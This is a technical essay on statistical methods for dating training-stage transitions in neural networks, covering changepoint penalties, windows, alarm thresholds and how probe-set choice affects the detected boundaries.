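Hoogland and colleagues place a stage boundary where a smoothed curve is flat. Other detectors pass the curve to a general changepoint algorithm, which cuts it into segments that behave differently, or to an alarm rule, which reports the first checkpoint at which a running total crosses a threshold. Both methods need numbers chosen by hand, and suitable values depend on the curve's scale and noise, both of which can differ greatly between a testbed and a larger model.

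### How a penalty sets the number of boundaries

Suppose a detector treats each stage as a run of checkpoints whose values scatter around one level. The squared distances between the values and the mean of their segment then measure how well a set of boundaries fits. An extra boundary never makes this fit worse, so minimizing the squared error alone would put nearly every checkpoint in a segment of its own. Penalized segmentation prevents this by charging a penalty P for each changepoint:

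total cost = squared error within segments + P · (number of changepoints)

According to *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (Truong, Oudre and Vayatis, 2018), a penalty that is too small makes the algorithm report changes that are only noise, while one that is too large makes it find only the most prominent changes, or none.

Forty checkpoints allow about 550 billion segmentations. PELT (pruned exact linear time), a widely used algorithm, finds the best one without trying them all. It works through the series one checkpoint at a time and stores the lowest total cost of segmenting the data so far. The best segmentation up to checkpoint t must consist of the best segmentation up to some earlier checkpoint s, plus one final segment, so PELT only has to compare the possible values of s. It also discards any s that can no longer be the last changepoint of a best segmentation,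 which saves time without affecting the answer.

The CROPS algorithm of Haynes, Eckley and Fearnhead (2014), in *Efficient penalty search for multiple changepoint problems*, finds the best segmentation for every penalty in a range. If Q(m) is the lowest squared error possible with m changepoints, the total cost Q(m) + P · m is a straight line in P. The lines for a larger number m₀ and a smaller number m₁ cross at

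P = ( Q(m₁) − Q(m₀) ) / (m₀ − m₁)

CROPS runs PELT at both ends of the penalty range, then at the penalty where the two resulting segmentations have equal penalised cost, and continues this way until no new segmentation appears. In an example that Haynes and colleagues plot for penalties from 5.5 to 11, six numbers of changepoints are optimal in different parts of the range. Eight changepoints are optimal for penalties from 8.2 to 9.2, and seven are optimal at a penalty of 10. Nine are never optimal, so a slight increase in the penalty can reduce the number of changepoints from ten to eight.

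### Carrying a penalty to a larger model

Consider n₁ checkpoints followed by n₂ checkpoints whose mean is higher by Δ. Without a boundary, both groups share one mean, which is n₂Δ/(n₁+n₂) above the first group's mean and n₁Δ/(n₁+n₂) below the second's. Squaring these distances and adding them over all checkpoints gives the error that a boundary would remove:

gain = Δ² · n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)

The algorithm accepts the boundary if the gain exceeds P.

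A common penalty is 2σ² ln T, where σ² is the noise variance and T is the number of checkpoints. In an invented testbed with 40 checkpoints, a noise variance of 1 and a shift of 3 halfway through, the gain is 9 × 20 × 20 / 40 = 90. This is well above the penalty of 7.4, so the boundary is easy to find.

Suppose a larger model gives a curve of the same shape, with the shift and the noise both ten times as large. The gain rises to 9,000, and the matching penalty is 738. With the penalty frozen at 7.4, PELT still finds the real boundary, but it also splits the curve where there is only noise. At any split chosen in advance, noise alone produces an average gain of 100, and the gain exceeds 7.4 about 79% of the time. PELT looks for the most favourable splits, so it would break the curve into many short segments. If the shift and the noise were instead a tenth of their size in the testbed, the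 gain would be 0.9, and PELT with the frozen penalty would miss a boundary that is just as clear relative to the noise as the original.

This mistake is easy to make with default software settings. The *cpop* package (Fearnhead and Grose, 2022), which finds changes in slope, defaults to a penalty of 2 ln T and a noise standard deviation of 1. A researcher who runs it on an LLC curve without changing these defaults is using the frozen penalty from the example above.

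Penalties with the same name can also differ. Haynes and colleagues give the Schwarz (or Bayesian) information criterion as p ln T for data with unit noise, where p is the number of parameters that a changepoint adds. Counting both the new mean and the changepoint's position gives 2 ln T, which is 7.4 in the example. Truong and colleagues give the penalty for a shift in mean as σ² ln T, which is 3.7. At a split chosen in advance, noise alone exceeds 3.7 about 5.5% of the time and 7.4 about 0.7% of the time. False changepoints are more likely than this because the algorithm can choose among 39 splits.

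The smallest shift the algorithm can detect also depends on where the shift occurs. With a penalty of 7.4, a shift halfway through the 40 checkpoints has to be at least 0.86, while one that leaves only three checkpoints on one side has to be at least 1.6. Adding checkpoints to a short stage therefore makes the stage easier to detect, even if the model's behaviour is the same.

### What standardizing can and can't fix

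One remedy is to standardize each curve by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This makes the original curve and the tenfold larger one identical. The standard deviation includes the shift as well as the noise, so the gain falls from 90 to about 28, still well above 7.4.

However, a larger change elsewhere in the curve can hide the shift. Suppose the values rise by 30 after the first 10 checkpoints and by another 3 after checkpoint 25. The second rise has a gain of 67.5 before standardizing. The first rise brings the total variance to about 189, so the standardized gain is only 0.36 and the boundary disappears. This problem is likely in practice because LLC curves often start with a steep rise, as the regression transformer's did in its second stage.

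Dividing by the noise alone avoids this problem. A researcher can estimate the noise by rerunning the sampler with different seeds at several checkpoints. If the noise changes during training, the *cpop* package accepts a separate variance for each checkpoint.

### Correlated noise and gradual change

The penalty 2σ² ln T assumes that errors at different checkpoints are independent. Fearnhead and Grose say that positively correlated noise often requires a larger penalty, because neighbouring errors of the same sign can look like a shift. If each error has a correlation of 0.5 with the next and the correlation halves with every further checkpoint, the difference between the means of two long segments has roughly three times the variance it would have with independent errors. The penalty should then be about three times as large.

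Estimating σ² from the differences between neighbouring checkpoints makes this worse. With a correlation of 0.5, the estimate is half the true variance, which leaves the penalty about six times too low overall. Reusing the sampler's random seed at every checkpoint, as Hoogland and colleagues do, creates such correlation, and so does smoothing the curve before segmenting it.

Steady trends cause a different error, because an algorithm that only fits constant levels has to approximate a slope with a series of steps. For example, a straight line that rises by 10 over 40 checkpoints has no stages, but with a penalty of 7.4 the best segmentation has four boundaries, after checkpoints 8, 16, 24 and 32. With a penalty of 60, it has one, after checkpoint 20. The penalty therefore changes where the boundaries fall as well as how many there are.

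Fitting connected straight lines suits such curves better. Fearnhead and Grose's algorithm does this, with a penalty for each change in slope. They warn against taking differences between neighbouring values and looking for shifts in their mean, because this discards much of the information about where the slope changed.

A slope detector and the plateau rule of Hoogland and colleagues mark different points on a curve. If a curve rises until step 800, stays flat until step 1,000 and then rises again, the slope detector reports boundaries at steps 800 and 1,000, while the plateau rule reports one boundary somewhere between them. Two studies using different methods can therefore place boundaries at different steps even when all their settings are suitable.

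### Default settings, tuned settings and learned penalties

*An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms* (Van den Burg and Williams, 2020) measured how much settings matter on real data. The researchers collected 37 series, such as oil prices and national output, and had five people mark the abrupt changes in each. They then ran 13 algorithms, first with each software package's default settings and then with a grid of settings, keeping the best result for each series. The scores below, where 1 is perfect, combine the share of reported changepoints that match a marked one with the share of marked changepoints that the algorithm found.

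| Method | Default settings | Best settings for each series |
|---|---|---|
| PELT | 0.674 | 0.864 |
| Binary segmentation | 0.698 | 0.873 |
| RFPOP, designed to resist outliers | 0.476 | 0.870 |
| Always reporting no change | 0.645 | 0.645 |

With default settings, no algorithm was significantly better than always reporting no change. Differences in scale can't explain this, because van den Burg and Williams had standardized every series. Evidently, a frozen setting can also fail because of differences in noise and shape.

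The scores in the last column are an upper limit, because Van den Burg and Williams chose those settings using the human markings, which a researcher with a new series wouldn't have. The markings were also uncertain in places, since some annotators found it hard to decide how to mark a change that takes several time steps, as most changes in an LLC curve do.

Another approach is to learn the penalty from labelled examples. *Linear time dynamic programming for the exact path of optimal models* (2020) summarizes a framework that Toby Hocking and colleagues published in 2013. People label regions of each training series with the number of changepoints they expect there. A program finds the penalties whose changepoints best match the labels, then fits a function that predicts a suitable penalty from features of the series. *Penalty Learning for Optimal Partitioning using Multilayer Perceptron*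 (2024) explains that the target for each series is an interval, since many penalties can give the same number of changepoints. A series with no changepoints may set only a lower limit on the penalty.

The formula 2σ² ln T is a fixed rule of the same type and predicts the penalty from the noise and the length of the series. A learned rule could also account for correlated noise or trends if the labelled series contained them. For stage detectors, the labels could come from testbeds with known dates, but the predicted penalty would be reliable only for curves that resemble the testbed curves.

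The target interval also shows how much a curve can change before a frozen penalty fails. In the 40-checkpoint example, the real boundary has a gain of 90 and the penalty is 7.4, so the curve could shrink by a factor of about 3.5 before the algorithm missed the boundary. The penalty is less robust to an increase in noise. Doubling the noise would raise the share of splits at which noise exceeds the penalty from 0.7% to about 17%.

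### Minimum segments on a logarithmic schedule

Many changepoint programs also let the user set a minimum segment length, so that one or two odd values can't form a stage. *The Ignition Index* used PELT with a minimum of three checkpoints. Its 19 checkpoints are at steps 0, 1, 2 and 4, then at roughly doubling intervals up to step 143,000. Three checkpoints therefore cover two training steps at the start of training and 111,000 at the end. A segment that starts at step 256 has to include steps 512 and 1,000, so the next boundary can't come before step 2,000.

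Such a schedule would hide one of the stages that Hoogland and colleagues found in their language model. The LLC falls between steps 6,500 and 8,500, and the schedule would have only one checkpoint in that range, at step 8,000. A minimum of three checkpoints would therefore exclude the stage at any penalty. With the study's spacing of 100 steps, the stage contains about 20 checkpoints, so the same minimum would not exclude it.

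The minimum segment length matters for the earlier example from *The Ignition Index*, where the Pythia model with 410 million parameters has a boundary at step 256 and the model with 1.4 billion has none. In the smaller model, the index averages 39.6 over the nine checkpoints before step 256 and 66.0 over the ten from step 256 onwards. One of those ten values, at step 1,000, is close to 300, the highest value the fitting procedure allows, and the paper calls it a likely artefact. Without it, the later average is about 40, so the rise disappears. PELT cannot isolate this value in its own segment because each segment must contain at least three checkpoints. From step 4,000, the index settles between about 10 and 30, below its starting level, so the curve looks more like a temporary peak than a lasting rise.

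It is hard to tell whether the model or the settings explain the missing boundary in the larger model, because the paper's appendix on training dynamics gives the minimum segment length but not the penalty or cost function. The values it reports make a squared-error cost unlikely. With that cost, a boundary at step 256 in the smaller model would have a gain of about 3,300. A boundary at step 4,000 would have a gain of about 7,000 if the last six values average 25, so PELT would have placed the boundary there instead.

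In the larger model, the index is at least 100 at five of the first 13 checkpoints and near zero at the last six. A boundary between these two groups would have a gain of at least 7,000. With a squared-error cost, any penalty low enough for the detector to accept a boundary at step 256 in the smaller model would also have led it to accept one in the larger model. The reported results therefore probably depend on a different cost function or on penalties that differed between the models.

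The missing boundary is therefore weak evidence that the larger model lacks the stage. Running CROPS on both curves with the same cost function would show which boundaries persist over a wide range of penalties, and with 19 values per curve it would take almost no time. It wouldn't remove the artefacts. That would require less noisy measurements, and the study used only 200 sentences per task at each checkpoint.

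### Windows that shift a date

A window can be part of the rule or part of the statistic. Truong and colleagues describe a rule that slides two adjacent windows along the series and places a changepoint where their contents differ most. It can't test positions less than one window length from either end of the series, and it has trouble separating two changes that fall within the same window. When checkpoints are saved on a logarithmic schedule, two windows with the same number of checkpoints cover very different amounts of training.

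*Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026) uses a window to compute the statistic itself. The method collects W successive changes in a model's parameters and finds the main directions in which the model moved and the strength of each. Xu's theory links stage changes to the opening or closing of gaps between the strengths of neighbouring directions. Most of the experiments use W = 10. For two tasks, matching brackets and translating commands into actions, there were too few checkpoints before the models generalized, so Xu used windows of 3 and 5. A window of 3 gives only three strengths and two gaps, so its results are hard to compare with those from longer windows.

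Xu tested the window length in a model that learned three arithmetic tasks. The theory predicts each direction's contribution to the change in loss from the slope of the loss along that direction and a measure of the direction's stability. The table gives the correlation between this prediction and an estimate of the actual contribution.

| Window W | Training steps covered | Correlation with stability | Correlation without stability |
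|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 4,000 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| 30 | 6,000 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 40 | 8,000 | 0.68 | 0.35 |

Short windows contain too little data to measure stability, so including stability makes the prediction worse. Including it helps at W = 30, but that window covers 6,000 steps of a transition that Xu studied over 16,000 steps. A window long enough to measure stability reliably may therefore be too long to date the transition precisely.

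The sweep did not measure timing, but another of Xu's results did. With W = 10, the validation loss (the loss on held-out data) changes one position before the gap, but with W = 20 the apparent order reverses and the gap changes one position before the loss. Xu says the theory predicts this, because a longer window averages over more steps and makes the gap an early indicator.

How windows are dated could also contribute. Xu dates a window by its first update in one definition and by its last in another. If windows are dated by their first update, a sudden change can affect a ten-update window dated up to nine updates before the change, and a twenty-update window dated up to 19 before. Lengthening the window would then make the gap appear to lead, even if it had no predictive value. Dating each window by its centre would remove most of this effect. A claim that a signal gives advance warning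 requires a stricter test, in which each window contains only updates from before its date.

### A fixed threshold across architectures

The simplest rule marks a transition whenever a statistic changes by more than a fixed amount. *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training-Time Predictor of Test Accuracy in ResNets* (Jithendrakumar, 2026) applied such a rule to three image models with 18, 50 and 101 layers. The statistic was class separability, the share of the variation in a model's internal activity that comes from differences between image classes. Jithendrakumar measured it every five epochs during 50 epochs of training. The rule marked a transition if separability in any of four blocks of layers had changed since the last measurement by more than 5% of its initial value.

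On the CIFAR-10 images, the 18-layer model averaged 0.7 transitions, the 50-layer model 7.7 and the 101-layer model 8.7. Fifty epochs contain only ten intervals between measurements, so the rule marked nearly every interval in the deeper models and almost none in the shallow one. A 5% threshold may be too low for the deeper models and too high for the shallow one. Jithendrakumar reports that transition times agree to within one epoch across training runs of the same model, but such agreement is almost guaranteed when the rule marks nearly every interval.

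Dividing by the initial value also makes the threshold depend on where a model starts. A change of 0.006 counts as a transition if separability begins at 0.1, but the change has to exceed 0.02 if separability begins at 0.4. How often the researcher measures matters too. A steady change of 6% over five epochs counts once if measurements are five epochs apart, but never if they are one epoch apart.

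Jithendrakumar did not test other thresholds and had not saved the separability curves needed to do so later. As a partial check, the study compares the ordinary correlation between the number of transitions and test accuracy on CIFAR-10 (−0.84) with the rank correlation (−0.78), which uses only the order of the runs. Jithendrakumar argues that the conclusion would therefore hold for any threshold that keeps the runs in the same order.

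Changing the threshold can change which run has more transitions. Suppose one run has three changes of 6% and another has one change of 20% and four of 4%. At a threshold of 5%, the first run has three transitions and the second has one. At 3%, the first still has three, but the second has five. Jithendrakumar acknowledges that the check is weaker than a full sweep. The check also concerns only the number of transitions, so it provides no evidence about when they occur.

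### Alarm thresholds from another data distribution

Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, tested alarm rules on training runs where the time of a real change was known. Kakati trained small encoders without labels. An encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numerical features. A simulator generated the images from three known factors, two for a pattern's shape and one for its energy. At each checkpoint, Kakati measured readability, or how well a linear formula could recover the three factors from the features.

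In nine of ten runs with the default settings, readability rose, fell abruptly and never returned to its peak. The training loss kept falling, and Kakati found that most of the 11 label-free signals, which are available in ordinary training where the true factors are unknown, kept improving. Kakati dated the onset of each decline to the first checkpoint after the peak at which readability had lost a fifth of its eventual drop. Even this reference onset depends on the chosen fraction, which Kakati fixed after looking at most of the runs.

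The test used three standard alarm rules. Each receives a series of standardized values v, which should stay near zero while nothing unusual happens:

- CUSUM adds up v − 0.5 at each checkpoint and resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. A second total does the same for downward changes.
- EWMA keeps a running average, made up of 20% of the new value and 80% of the old average.
- Page–Hinkley also adds up v − 0.5, but without resetting, and compares the total with its earlier lowest and highest points.

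Kakati set the thresholds using control runs trained on a different distribution of shapes, on which no run declined. Each of the two versions of the projector, a small network attached to the encoder during training, had four control runs. The threshold was 1.1 times the highest value the alarm statistic reached in any of those four runs. An alarm was timely if it came within ten epochs before or after the onset. Checkpoints were ten epochs apart by then, so a timely alarm had to fall on one of three checkpoints.

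Kakati tried two ways of standardizing the values. The first compared each run with its own values from epochs 30 to 60. Its weakness is that scoring also started at epoch 30, and 7 of the 26 scored declines began within that period. The second, which Kakati designed after seeing the initial results, compared each change with the typical change in the control runs at the same epoch.

Even the best combinations of signal, rule and procedure gave timely alarms in only 9 of the 26 declines. Three signals reached this number, and they differed in how often they raised an alarm in the 13 runs without a decline:

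| Signal | Timely alarms (of 26) | False alarms (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| TwoNN, an estimate of the features' dimension | 9 | 6 or 7 |
| α-ReQ, computed without subtracting the mean | 9 | 5 |
| SIGReg, a term of the training loss | 9 | 2 |

The other standard signals reached at most 6, and the training loss reached 4. Kakati picked the best combinations from many after seeing the results, so 9 of 26 is probably optimistic. Six of SIGReg's nine timely alarms were in runs with the wider projector, which Kakati scored only from epoch 30 to 150. An alarm at a random checkpoint in that period would have about a 23% chance of being timely.

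### A bad threshold or a signal without a warning

Low detection rates could mean that the thresholds transferred badly or that the signals contained no warning. A bad transfer can delay a CUSUM alarm or prevent it entirely, as an invented example shows. Suppose a decline raises v to 1.5 and the threshold is 4. The total grows by 1 per checkpoint and reaches the threshold after four checkpoints, or 40 epochs. If the control runs are twice as noisy as the new run, standardizing by their noise halves v to 0.75. The total then grows by 0.25 per checkpoint and reaches the threshold after 160 epochs. If the control runs are three times as noisy, v is 0.5 and the total doesn't grow, so it never triggers an alarm.

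Page–Hinkley also has a problem with run length. In Kakati's version, the total falls by 0.5 per checkpoint even when v is zero, so the statistic keeps growing when nothing happens. It reaches 6.5 after the 13 checkpoints from epoch 30 to 150, which would give a threshold of 7.15. A longer run in which nothing happened would cross that threshold at epoch 170. Kakati avoided this by using control and test runs of the same length.

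The false alarms give some evidence about the transfer. If the control runs behaved like the test runs without a decline, a new run would exceed all four controls about one time in five, and the factor of 1.1 would make this somewhat rarer, so at most about 2.6 false alarms would be expected in 13 runs. SIGReg's two false alarms are consistent with that, but TwoNN's six or seven suggest that its control runs were a poor guide, although 13 runs are too few to be sure.

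Changing the calibration also helped for one signal, κ, which compares the strongest and weakest directions in the features. Comparing κ with control runs at the same epoch greatly reduced false alarms and kept the number of timely alarms about the same, but that number was still at most 5.

Kakati's strongest evidence that the signals were at fault comes from a version of the LiDAR signal that used information unavailable in ordinary training. With thresholds from the same control runs, this version gave timely alarms in 23 to 25 of the 26 declines and at most one false alarm. The calibration can therefore work when a signal responds clearly to the decline. A lower threshold would probably not have helped most of the other signals much, because eight of the 11 looked better after the onset in the declining runs than in the runs without a decline.

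A threshold sweep would separate the two explanations more directly. For each signal, a researcher could gradually lower the threshold and count timely and false alarms at each value. If some threshold catches most declines with few false alarms, the signal contains a warning and the original threshold was unsuitable. If both counts rise together, a better threshold won't help that combination of signal and rule. Another rule might still detect the decline, and Kakati notes that the study tested only three.

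## Choosing the probe set

The examples in the probe set determine what a detector's curve contains, so they limit which transitions any rule can find in it.

### Two skills in one average

Suppose a model learns one skill after checkpoint 10 and another after checkpoint 30, out of 40 checkpoints. It gets every question on a skill wrong until it learns that skill, and every one right afterwards. If a share p of the probe set tests the first skill and the rest tests the second, average accuracy is 0 through checkpoint 10, p from checkpoint 11 through 30, and 1 after that.

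A detector that fits a single changepoint places the split where the squared error is smallest. A split after checkpoint 10 puts 20 values of p and 10 values of 1 in the same segment, for an error of 6.67(1 − p)². A split after checkpoint 30 has an error of 6.67p². No split between them has a lower error than both. The boundary is therefore at checkpoint 30 when p is below one half and at checkpoint 10 when p is above it. In a probe set of 100 questions, raising the number on the first skill from 49 to 51 moves the boundary from checkpoint 30 to checkpoint 10, although the model is the same.

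Allowing a second changepoint helps only if both skills have enough questions. When p is below one half, adding the boundary at checkpoint 10 lowers the error by 6.67p². With measurement noise of 0.1, the penalty 2σ² ln T from the previous section is 0.074, so the algorithm adds this boundary only if p exceeds about 0.105. A skill with 8% of the questions would therefore not show up in the reported stages. The obvious remedy is to draw a separate curve for each skill.

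### Change dates for 67 grammar datasets

*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* took this approach with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 datasets that each contain 1,000 sentence pairs testing one point of English grammar. For each dataset, it identified when the log-perplexity gap between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences changed.

It used two methods. The first, its version of CUSUM, compares the mean gap before and after every possible split and picks the split with the largest difference, without an alarm threshold. The second, from the ruptures library, looks for any change in the distribution of the gap, including its spread, and takes the first changepoint it finds.

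The CUSUM dates run from step 350 to step 30,000, with a median of 1,500. The ruptures dates run only from step 3,450 to step 9,750, with a median of 6,850. Both methods give a date for every dataset. CUSUM would do so even for an unchanged dataset, because some split always has the largest difference, whereas the ruptures procedure could have classed a dataset as unchanged.

CUSUM and ruptures give dates within a factor of two of each other for only 6 of the 67 datasets. For four datasets, CUSUM puts the change at step 350 and ruptures puts it at step 9,750. The order of the changes can also differ between methods. For BLiMP's two datasets on superlative quantifiers such as "at least", CUSUM dates the first to step 350 and the second to step 24,000, while ruptures dates the first to step 8,200 and the second to step 4,900.

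The CUSUM formula probably explains much of this. It scores a split by the difference in means, without weighting by the number of checkpoints on each side as the squared-error gain does. That difference is largest at the earliest allowed split if the curve rises quickly and then levels off, and at the latest if the curve rises ever faster. On a straight line it is the same at every split, so noise determines which split is chosen, and noise is greatest near the ends, where one of the means is computed from few checkpoints. The dates do cluster towards the ends. Eighteen datasets have a change at step 350, the second checkpoint, and only three have one between steps 3,050 and 13,000.

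The study nevertheless chose CUSUM as its main method because the dates CUSUM gave differed more clearly between three kinds of learning curve. The study classified each curve by which sentence the model preferred, on average, in the first and last 30% of checkpoints.

| Model's preference | Datasets | Average CUSUM date | Average ruptures date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct early and late | 34 | 7,351 | 6,234 |
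| Wrong early, correct late | 9 | 20,367 | 6,994 |
| Wrong early and late | 24 | 5,542 | 6,798 |

This is a weak reason to prefer CUSUM, since the kinds and the dates come from the same curves. A gap that changes sign late in training tends to have a late shift in its mean. The choice also fits poorly with the study's main conclusion, that grammatical structure forms in a phase culminating around steps 5,000 to 7,000. Only two CUSUM dates fall in that range, compared with 20 ruptures dates, and another 24 ruptures dates fall just before it, at step 4,900. Some separate support comes from the model's attention weights, whose overall size began to differ between layers around steps 4,000 to 6,000.

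A single dataset within a benchmark can still measure more than one skill. In the dataset on intransitive verbs, one pair contrasts "Robert has saluted" with the ungrammatical "Robert has gone to". The words in the ungrammatical sentence are much more common, so a change on this dataset may show when the model learned word frequencies. In a dataset on questions, the model preferred the wrong sentence overall but did well on the pairs with singular nouns. An average over that dataset has the same problem as the two-skill example.

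The study adds a further imbalance by summing the perplexities of all 1,000 sentences before taking the logarithm. If 999 sentences had a perplexity of 100 and one had 100,000, that one sentence would make up half the sum and could largely determine the date.

### The same checkpoints measured on different text

An LLC estimate also has a probe set, the text on which the sampler measures the loss. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) vary this text in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. Their data-refined LLC keeps the checkpoint but replaces the training text with text from another source, both in the sampler's updates and in the average loss. They can also compute a weight-refined LLC by restricting the sampler to one part of the model, such as a single attention head.

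The method was applied to the two-layer language model whose stages Hoogland and colleagues had dated. Sources for the probe set included children's stories, Wikipedia articles, scientific abstracts, several human languages and computer code. The model's 5,000-token vocabulary limited the human languages to those with a Latin alphabet.

Except for the code curves, the curves look like the original shifted up or down. Among the abstracts, for example, mathematics gives the highest LLC, followed by computer science, physics and economics. A vertical shift doesn't change the slope at any point, so it can't move a boundary.

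The copies aren't exact, however, and the differences affect the short stage in which the LLC falls. This stage lasts from step 6,500 to step 8,500 on the original text, and from about step 5,500 to step 8,000 on some sources. On the children's stories, the human languages and the code, the fall flattens out.

Wang and colleagues think the sampler is a more likely cause than the text, because they had raised nβ from 23 to 30. The evidence is mixed. In the quadratic example, a higher nβ makes boundaries earlier, but only if γ stays the same. Wang and colleagues used a γ of 200, while Hoogland and colleagues give 100 in their text and 200 in a table. If γ doubled, the cutoff γ/nβ rose by about half, which would make boundaries later. And if all the sources were measured with the new setting, it can't fully explain why the LLC falls on some and flattens on others. Measuring the original text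 at both settings would separate the two causes.

Using code as the probe set changes the results more. The model has two induction heads, which help it copy from context. Measured on ordinary text, their weight-refined LLCs are nearly identical at the end of training, but on code one head's LLC is much higher and its curve peaks several thousand steps after the other's. To check this timing, Wang and colleagues disabled one head at a time and tracked how well the model still learned from context. The improvement due to each remaining head coincided with the peak in that head's curve. A probe set of code therefore shows two events where the whole-model curve on ordinary text has a single stage.

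They also used simpler models as probes. The model had to match the predictions of a transformer with one layer or none, instead of predicting real text. The zero-layer probe reveals the stage in which the model learns word pairs, and the one-layer probe reveals the stage in which it learns longer phrases. These probes help researchers find a stage they already suspect, but can't show that the stage matters for ordinary text.

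Measuring the LLC over only some of the weights can also reveal a stage. Wang and colleagues trained the model three more times and found that in some runs the whole-model LLC never fell after the phrase-learning stage. This weakens the earlier evidence that the fall occurs in every run. However, the LLC of the heads that store common phrases always began to fall at that point. In the runs where the whole-model LLC did not fall, increases elsewhere in the model may have cancelled this decrease.

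The LLC is defined at a minimum of the loss, and all these comparisons depart further from that definition. A checkpoint from the middle of training is even less likely to be at a minimum for text in another language than for its own training text, so a difference in LLC between two sources may partly reflect how far the checkpoint is from a minimum on each.

### Size and composition are separate questions

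Hoogland and colleagues tested how much data an LLC estimate needs. Using the sampler settings from their regression model, they varied the number of examples from which the sampler drew its minibatches, up to about a million. At representative checkpoints, the estimates quickly leveled off as the number grew. Minibatch size also had a negligible effect over the range they tried, whether they measured the loss on the minibatch used for the gradient or on a fresh one.

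The second result is reassuring only when nβ stays fixed. Under the rule nβ = m/log m, reducing the minibatch from 1,024 examples to 256 also reduces nβ from 148 to 46, which can move a boundary.

More examples from the same source make a curve less noisy, but they don't change what it measures. In the two-skill example, a probe set with 60% of its questions on the first skill gives a boundary at checkpoint 10 whether it has 100 questions or 10,000. Size affects the boundary only when the mix is close to even. If 55% of a large question bank tests the first skill, a random sample of 100 questions has about a 13% chance of containing fewer than 50 of them, which would move the boundary to checkpoint 30. With 1,000 questions, the chance of falling below half is under 0.1%.

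Kakati accidentally ran a clean test of probe-set composition, using the encoders that lost information about known image factors. LiDAR, one of the signals, measures how evenly the differences between groups of images spread across feature directions, after discounting differences within each group. Images in a group should be generated the same way as the training pairs, which share both shape and energy. But in the first evaluation, Kakati drew a new shape for every image, so the images in a group shared energy but not shape.

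Both versions used 64 groups of eight images. With the same calibration and two of the alarm rules, the results were very different:

| Images in a group | Timely alarms (of 26 declines) |
|---|---|
| Same energy, new shapes | 23 to 25 |
| Same energy, same shape | at most 1 |

The version with new shapes worked because its groups differed mainly in energy, so the strongest direction in LiDAR's calculation followed energy. When the encoder lost information about energy, this direction weakened and the differences between groups became more even across directions. The change in this direction's strength accounts for a median of 98% of the change in the logarithm of LiDAR.

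To confirm the explanation, Kakati added noise to the features of 21 runs that had not declined. Noise along the energy direction set off timely alarms in 12 to 14 of them, while noise along the shape direction set off none. The mistaken version therefore detects energy loss. It caught these declines because they involved all three factors, and it would probably miss a decline in shape alone.

Building such groups requires knowing which factors produced the images and being able to change one while holding another fixed. Nobody has that knowledge for ordinary photographs or text. The signal is also misleading, because a higher LiDAR score normally indicates better features, but here the score rose during the decline. In all 28 declining runs, a researcher who used the score to choose the best checkpoint would have picked one at or after the start of the decline.

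### What can go wrong on a larger model

A probe set that suits a small model may be too easy for a larger one. If the larger model already answers nearly every question correctly at its first saved checkpoint, the curve is flat and the detector finds no stage. Kakati found a similar problem with the least grainy images. A linear formula could recover the factors from even an untrained encoder with a score of 0.84 out of 1, compared with 0.56 for the default images. Training raised the score by only about 0.16, less than the size of a typical decline, so these runs couldn't show whether a decline of that size would have happened. Checking for this problem by measuring an untrained copy of the larger model takes little compute.

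A new tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, can change what a probe measures. To track common phrases, Hoogland and colleagues took the 50,257 entries in GPT-2's vocabulary and split them with their own 5,000-token tokenizer. For three-token phrases, they used the first 1,000 entries that split into three tokens. "Linux", for example, becomes "L", "in" and "ux". In a larger model that uses GPT-2's tokenizer, each of these phrases is a single token, so there is nothing to predict within it. Part of what looks like phrase learning in the small model is learning to spell, so the corresponding stage may come at a different point in the larger model's training or not appear at all.

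Changing the tokenizer can reverse a comparison between two sentences. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* divides each sentence's total log loss by its number of tokens. Suppose a grammatical sentence has a total loss of 30 and an ungrammatical one has 33, each over six tokens. The grammatical sentence has the lower average loss, 5 compared with 5.5. If another tokenizer splits a single-token verb in the ungrammatical sentence into three tokens and the totals stay the same, that sentence's average falls to 33/8, or about 4.1, which is now the lower of the two.

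Fixed token positions cause similar problems. The in-context learning score that Hoogland and colleagues use is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, so a more negative score means the model benefits more from a long context. The OPT model in the BLiMP study reads only 256 tokens at a time, so it has no 500th token. Even when the context is long enough, 50 tokens cover more text if the vocabulary is larger. A larger model may also learn to use the first 50 tokens well. If its loss then falls by 0.4 at both positions, the score doesn't change, but plotting the loss at many positions would reveal the improvement.

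Synthetic sequences avoid some of these problems because a researcher can generate them for any vocabulary. Hoogland and colleagues dated the formation of induction heads using 10,000 sequences of 128 tokens, in which one token appeared twice and nearly all the others were random. They measured how strongly each head attended to the first occurrence of the repeated token. Such sequences isolate the mechanism, but they look nothing like text or code. One of the two induction heads is most important for punctuation and special characters, which a random draw from a large vocabulary will rarely place in a realistic order. The probe may therefore date when a head can copy arbitrary tokens, which could be earlier or later than when the model starts to rely on it for real data. Even a small change to synthetic text can affect the result. Wang and colleagues found that the interaction between two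 groups of heads appeared at the expected time in sentences with nested brackets, but not in sentences with simple ones.

### Abruptness created by the metric

The way a probe set is scored can make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose a model's chance of getting each token right rises in a straight line from just over 50% at the first checkpoint to 100% at the fortieth. The best single changepoint is halfway, after checkpoint 20, although the curve has no stages. Now suppose each answer has ten tokens and counts only if all ten are right. If errors are independent, the score is the tenth power of the chance per token. It is 0.06 at checkpoint 20, 0.35 at checkpoint 32 and 1 at the end, and the best changepoint moves to checkpoint 32.

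Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo made this argument in 2023 about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. They showed that several such jumps became smooth when they replaced all-or-nothing scores with ones that give partial credit. They also noted that small test sets exaggerate jumps, because a low but growing success rate can look like zero. In the example above, the model at checkpoint 10 would get fewer than two answers right, on average, on a test of 200 questions.

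In a 2024 reply, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues dispute that the metric is the whole explanation. They compared models of different sizes, including mid-training checkpoints, by their loss on the training text. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain value and then improved, even with continuous scores.

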